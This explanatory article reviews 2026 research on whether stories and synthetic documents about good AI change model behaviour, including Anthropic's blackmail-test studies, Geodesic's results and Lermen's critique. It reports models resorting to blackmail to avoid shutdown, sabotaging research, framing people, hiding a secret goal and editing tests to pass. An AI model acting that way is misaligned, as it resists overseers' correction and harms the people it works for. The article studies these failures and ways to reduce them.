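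Fiction can change an assistant's behaviour in some conditions. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on synthetic stories in which one type of character has a distinctive trait, then checked whether the assistant showed that trait in ordinary conversation. In one set of stories, a helper gives good advice until someone insults them, then gives harmful advice that sounds helpful. The assistant learned to do the same. These stories were very short and had no clear plot, so the trait took up much more of the text than it does in a novel. The researchers also formatted the stories as replies to a user, which is closer to an assistant's normal work than a book in the midtraining data is. The result fits the idea that good AI behaviour took up too little of the text in Silverbook's stories, but it does not show that removing the plots would have made them work.

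Geodesic's researchers say they still lack a direct comparison and would like to make one by training a model on short documents about the special being, produced in the same way as the good-AI documents. The XXF stories differ from those documents in form, subject, stakes and how closely they match the test, so nobody can say which of these differences made the stories fail.

### Silverbook's verdict

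In *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook described Geodesic's findings as "mildly positive". He wrote of the plan to have a model play a benevolent angel, "In short, this works." The researchers had compared several kinds of training text and found that the stories did badly, so they called the same experiment a negative result. "Mildly positive" fairly describes the special-token model's lead over the ordinary one, but "this works" is too strong until the special-token model also beats the filtered baseline.

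Silverbook accepted that the stories had fallen short. He wrote that they seemed "tentatively less effective" than dense, repetitive text stating that the angels are always good and that the model is one of them. This is a reasonable guess from the results, but the published experiment did not test it. Its dense documents were about AIs, and the researchers say they still need to try dense documents about the special being.

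He had also become "a bit more pessimistic" about fiction as an efficient way to give an AI a character. He compared models to babies, who seem to prefer very simple and repetitive plots, and proposed using the equivalent of *CocoMelon*, a cartoon for toddlers, in the next experiment. The XXF stories were repetitive, but he suspected that they were "not nearly repetitive enough" for training. If he is right, a publishing house would struggle to sell the stories that work best as training data.

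One reader suggested interactive stories instead, in which the model chooses what happens next. It would first choose between good options, and later have to choose the good one under pressure, when a bad one was easier. Such stories would be much closer to Geodesic's successful documents, which also focus on a single difficult choice.

Silverbook doubted that the angel stories would be very useful in a real product, since they would mislead the model about what it is. A reader had proposed making the angel a metaphor for an AI, which would remove the falsehood but would also link the angel again to everything about AI in the model's training data.

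## Anthropic's 2026 results and the dispute over them

In February 2026 three Anthropic researchers recommended adding stories about good AI to training data, which Silverbook had already tried. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) named the idea that post-training selects the assistant from the personas a model learned in pretraining. The researchers don't claim the idea is original, and they list nostalgebraist among their predecessors. They argue that the assistant takes after the AIs in the training text because it is an AI itself, and that many of those AIs are bad role models.

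Their most vivid example comes from Claude Opus 4. The researchers wrote the start of the model's private reasoning, a remark about taking care not to reveal its secret goal, and the model went on to name the goal as "making paperclips". An AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips is a stock figure in writing about AI risk, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded such a goal. However, their opening words presupposed a secret goal, so the example shows where the model got its answer but doesn't show that it had this goal.

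Sam Marks and colleagues suggest generating stories about admirable AIs and adding them to pretraining or midtraining. They think this matters most for traits that are rare in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off. Marks had earlier warned that rewards for cheating could teach a model to cheat regardless of what it had read. The two views are compatible, since the stories can help without protecting against bad rewards.

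### The blackmail test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a fault Anthropic had found in 2025: models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. In one fictional scenario, the model handles a company's email and reads messages showing that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair or let the wipe go ahead.

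The researchers considered three explanations for the blackmail. Rewards for good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged it, or training in other skills might have produced it as a side effect. They came to favour the third, that safety training had left a gap and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without the tools that an AI agent uses.

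A test that varied the AI's name fits this explanation. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. Safety training had apparently improved the character called Claude more than the model's idea of AIs in general.

### What the stories added

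Kutasov and colleagues first tried stories without other documents. They generated the stories by giving a base model (one without post-training) Anthropic's constitution, a note introducing a story by Claude about a superintelligent AI that embodies the constitution, and a title. They then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary example conversations. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories, even though the stories were not written about blackmail or the other test situations.

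This run separates the effect of the stories from that of Anthropic's documents about its constitution, but not from that of the constitution itself, which was in the prompt for every story. It also doesn't show whether the AI's good conduct in the stories helped, because the comparison model was trained on no extra fiction. In OpenAI's experiment with Geodesic's documents, even the ones about bad AIs improved behaviour on some tests. A model trained on neutral stories would have been a better comparison.

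A second experiment added about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to a collection of constitution documents, which included invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The stories cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many showed an AI setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm in ordinary difficult conversations with users, and narrated its thoughts and feelings. The researchers believe the portrayal of psychological health matters, but concede that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

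The largest reported drop in the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, came from a big set of constitution documents with an emphasis on stories. The stories account for only part of that drop, because the rate also kept falling as the researchers added more documents, up to 350 million tokens.

A much smaller dataset of "difficult advice" conversations did better on a related measure. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or escaping oversight, and the assistant helps the user think it through. Claude Sonnet 4 began with an average misalignment rate of 22% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced the rate to about 1%. Training on 30 million tokens in which an AI declined temptations like those in the tests had only reduced it to 15%.

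Most of the improvement came from the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19%. That rate measures something different from the 19% blackmail rate. The methods also started from different models, since the stories went into a base model and the advice went into one that had already been post-trained. The two methods were not compared directly, but the advice had a large effect with very little text, and it was ordinary chat training rather than fiction.

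The researchers also tested whether the gains survived reinforcement learning by rewarding four versions of a small Claude model for harmless behaviour. Three of the versions had already been trained on constitution documents, and the benefits of that training persisted. Kutasov and colleagues describe this as a result about stories too, but none of the four versions had been trained on stories alone.

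### Why Anthropic's stories may have worked better

Anthropic generated its own stories, and they differed from Silverbook's in several ways that might matter.

| | Silverbook's stories, as Geodesic tested them | Anthropic's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 881 million tokens of novels; 346 million of XXF stories | 14 million tokens, then about 30 million |
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Commercial Claude models |
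| Stage | Mixed into midtraining | Between pretraining and chat training |
| Character | An AI companion, often not the lead; an invented being | An AI, in some stories Claude |
| Emphasis | A borrowed plot; choices and their consequences | Following the constitution; later, narrated thoughts and feelings |
| Test | Choosing between two described actions | Acting in a simulated job |

The novels contained about sixty times as much text as Anthropic's first set, so a shortage of text does not explain the different results. The two sets were also used at a similar stage of training. Differences in the model, the content or the test could still explain the results, but nobody has changed one of these while holding the others fixed. Training a Claude model on Silverbook's novels, or Geodesic's model on Anthropic's stories, would help to separate their effects.

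*Story Imprinting* provides independent evidence that the choice of character matters. In its stories, when characters were told not to do something, helpful ones started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. After training on both kinds of story, the assistant was more likely to talk about bees. All the characters were human, so a character need not be an AI to influence an assistant, but it helps if the two are alike. An angel who advises a farmer may therefore be a better model for an assistant than a robot with a small part in an adventure story.

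The same researchers found support for narrating a character's inner life. They wrote stories in which a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets but shows signs of disliking the work in their body language. After training on these stories, the assistant became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks, although no character had said they disliked them. This suggests that stories can teach a model a character's motives as well as their behavior.

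### Simon Lermen's critique

Anthropic made a bolder claim when it announced the blackmail research on social media. It said it believed the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Many large accounts shared the remark, Elon Musk commented on it, and people took it as proof that writing about dangerous AI makes AI dangerous. On 11 May Simon Lermen responded on LessWrong with *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*.

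Lermen accepts that pretraining influences how a model behaves, but argues that the experiments do not show that fiction about evil AI caused the blackmail. The model might have learned from stories about people and played the scene as a disgruntled employee would. The scenario encourages this, since an affair mentioned in an email is an obvious plot device. Or reinforcement learning might have given the model a weak drive for power, which blackmail would serve. In either case, training on many stories about good AIs could have overwhelmed the tendency to blackmail.

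One commenter replied that advice data can be the better fix even if the problem came from pretraining. The commenter also argued that the stories' success, and its persistence through later training, show that pretraining still matters after post-training. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's explanation that there was a gap in safety training, though the persistence result is not about stories alone. It does not establish which part of the pretraining text caused the problem, and the commenter thought role-play and the contrived scenario had probably contributed a lot.

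The paperclip example is better evidence on that narrower point, because a secret goal of making paperclips is unlikely to come from text about disgruntled employees. Geodesic's filtering experiment also points to text about AI, since removing that text lowered the misalignment rate. Neither result involves blackmail. Researchers could settle the matter by removing stories about evil AIs from one model's pretraining text and stories about human blackmailers from another's, then running the blackmail test on both.

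Lermen next objects that a much more capable AI with almost any goal can work out that power would help it reach that goal. It does not need to get the idea from fiction, just as a model trying to pass a coding test can work out for itself that editing the test would succeed. Commenters answered that intelligence does not determine an AI's goals, and that stories might influence them. One said the question is whether the AI will think of itself as the sort of AI that takes over the world. Stories about good AIs might then affect an AI's goals, but they would be little protection if the goals turned out wrong.

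Lermen also considers a persona too unstable to rely on, because pretraining teaches a model to switch between millions of characters, users can trick it into dropping its usual one, and a superintelligent AI would have to stay in character indefinitely. A commenter agreed that personas may be unreliable, but said that shaping the persona is currently the most effective way to influence a model's values, and asked for a better method. Marks and colleagues themselves leave open whether some of a model's goals come from outside its persona. If some do, good role models may not affect those goals.

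Lermen lastly argues that the theory puts pressure on critics of AI companies to keep quiet, even though a company that trains a dangerous model on science fiction is responsible for the result. There was little disagreement about this. Several commenters said that people should be free to discuss the risks, and one said that the companies should filter their data. One of Geodesic's researchers recalled similar jibes on social media in January, although their paper had not called for self-censorship.

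Lermen considered more positive stories like those from Silverbook's project "possibly marginally useful", but thought many would probably be naive because a realistic good future with AI is hard to imagine.

### Whether post-training still wins

The AI Futures Project had expected post-training to outweigh anything a model picked up from stories. Anthropic's results count against the strongest version of that view, since training on documents before post-training still affected behaviour afterwards. But the reinforcement learning in Anthropic's test rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The AI Futures Project was more worried about rewards for finishing hard tasks. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages cheating.

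OpenAI had rewarded its models for solving problems, and in its tests of conversation and agent work, more of this reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than the documents did. Blackmail was the only conversation test on which behaviour did not improve during reinforcement learning, though the good-AI documents had helped there. Blackmail is also Anthropic's main example, and it may therefore be unusually sensitive to what a model has read about AI.

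The clearest evidence for combining the two stages comes from Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a model on documents that explained the same taste in cheese differently, one set as a preference for affordable things and the other as a preference for American things. Both copies then had identical training on cheese preferences, and each applied the preference from its documents to new subjects, such as art or politics. In another test, training on documents about good principles and then on example conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither stage alone reduced harmful actions nearly as much, although one model did about as well without the documents when it had enough examples that included written reasoning.

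Documents can therefore decide what a model learns from ambiguous examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a small number of clearer examples can undo this. Their models read documents about dispatchers who either followed a charter of fair rules or sought the highest profit, and then chose crews for trading ships. When the later training examples fitted both motives, a model that had read about the charter followed it in 90% of cases where the two conflicted. When 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit instead, the figure fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

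In another of their tests, replacing the examples with reinforcement learning cut the documents' effect by about three-quarters. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods than theirs. Post-training can also spread good behaviour widely without special documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas it was trained on.

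On this evidence, stories have the most influence where post-training doesn't cover a situation or covers it ambiguously, and much less where it provides even a small clear signal. Stories can still matter, because no company can train a model on every situation that will come up.

### Stories or explicit reflections

Silverbook had begun to suspect that plain, repetitive statements would teach a character better than plots. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested a method that used no plots. They inserted comments into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents, and half of those documents were harmful and half harmless. The comments averaged 53 tokens and judged the preceding text by a written list of values, in the assistant's first-person voice.

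Their main models had three billion parameters. Those trained on the comments from the start of pretraining made safer choices in moral dilemmas than one trained on them only at the end, by 19 percentage points. The difference was only about four points in a smaller model with less training. Adding the comments only at the end was enough to make a model resist users' attempts to trick it into harmful answers. The safer choices in dilemmas also depended on post-training with assistant answers in the same style as the comments. The researchers have not yet tested whether the benefits persist after reinforcement learning.

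It also mattered whether the comments were in the first or third person. Third-person comments barely improved how well the smaller model followed the list of values. In an earlier report on the project, Minder, Jiao and colleagues suggested that first-person comments attach the values to the speaker, who later becomes the assistant, while third-person comments keep the values separate from the speaker. Most novels describe their AI in the third person, so this could be a weakness of Silverbook's format. But the stories in *Story Imprinting* also had third-person narration and still changed the assistant, perhaps because their characters spoke at length in their own voices.

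When Baines and colleagues replaced examples of dispatchers following certain rules with general descriptions of dispatchers who follow them, their models applied those rules less often. A story can supply such examples if the AI in it has a real decision to make. The result on timing also leaves open the possibility that the novels would work better if added earlier. Geodesic added them only in midtraining, but Silverbook had wanted them in the training text from the beginning.
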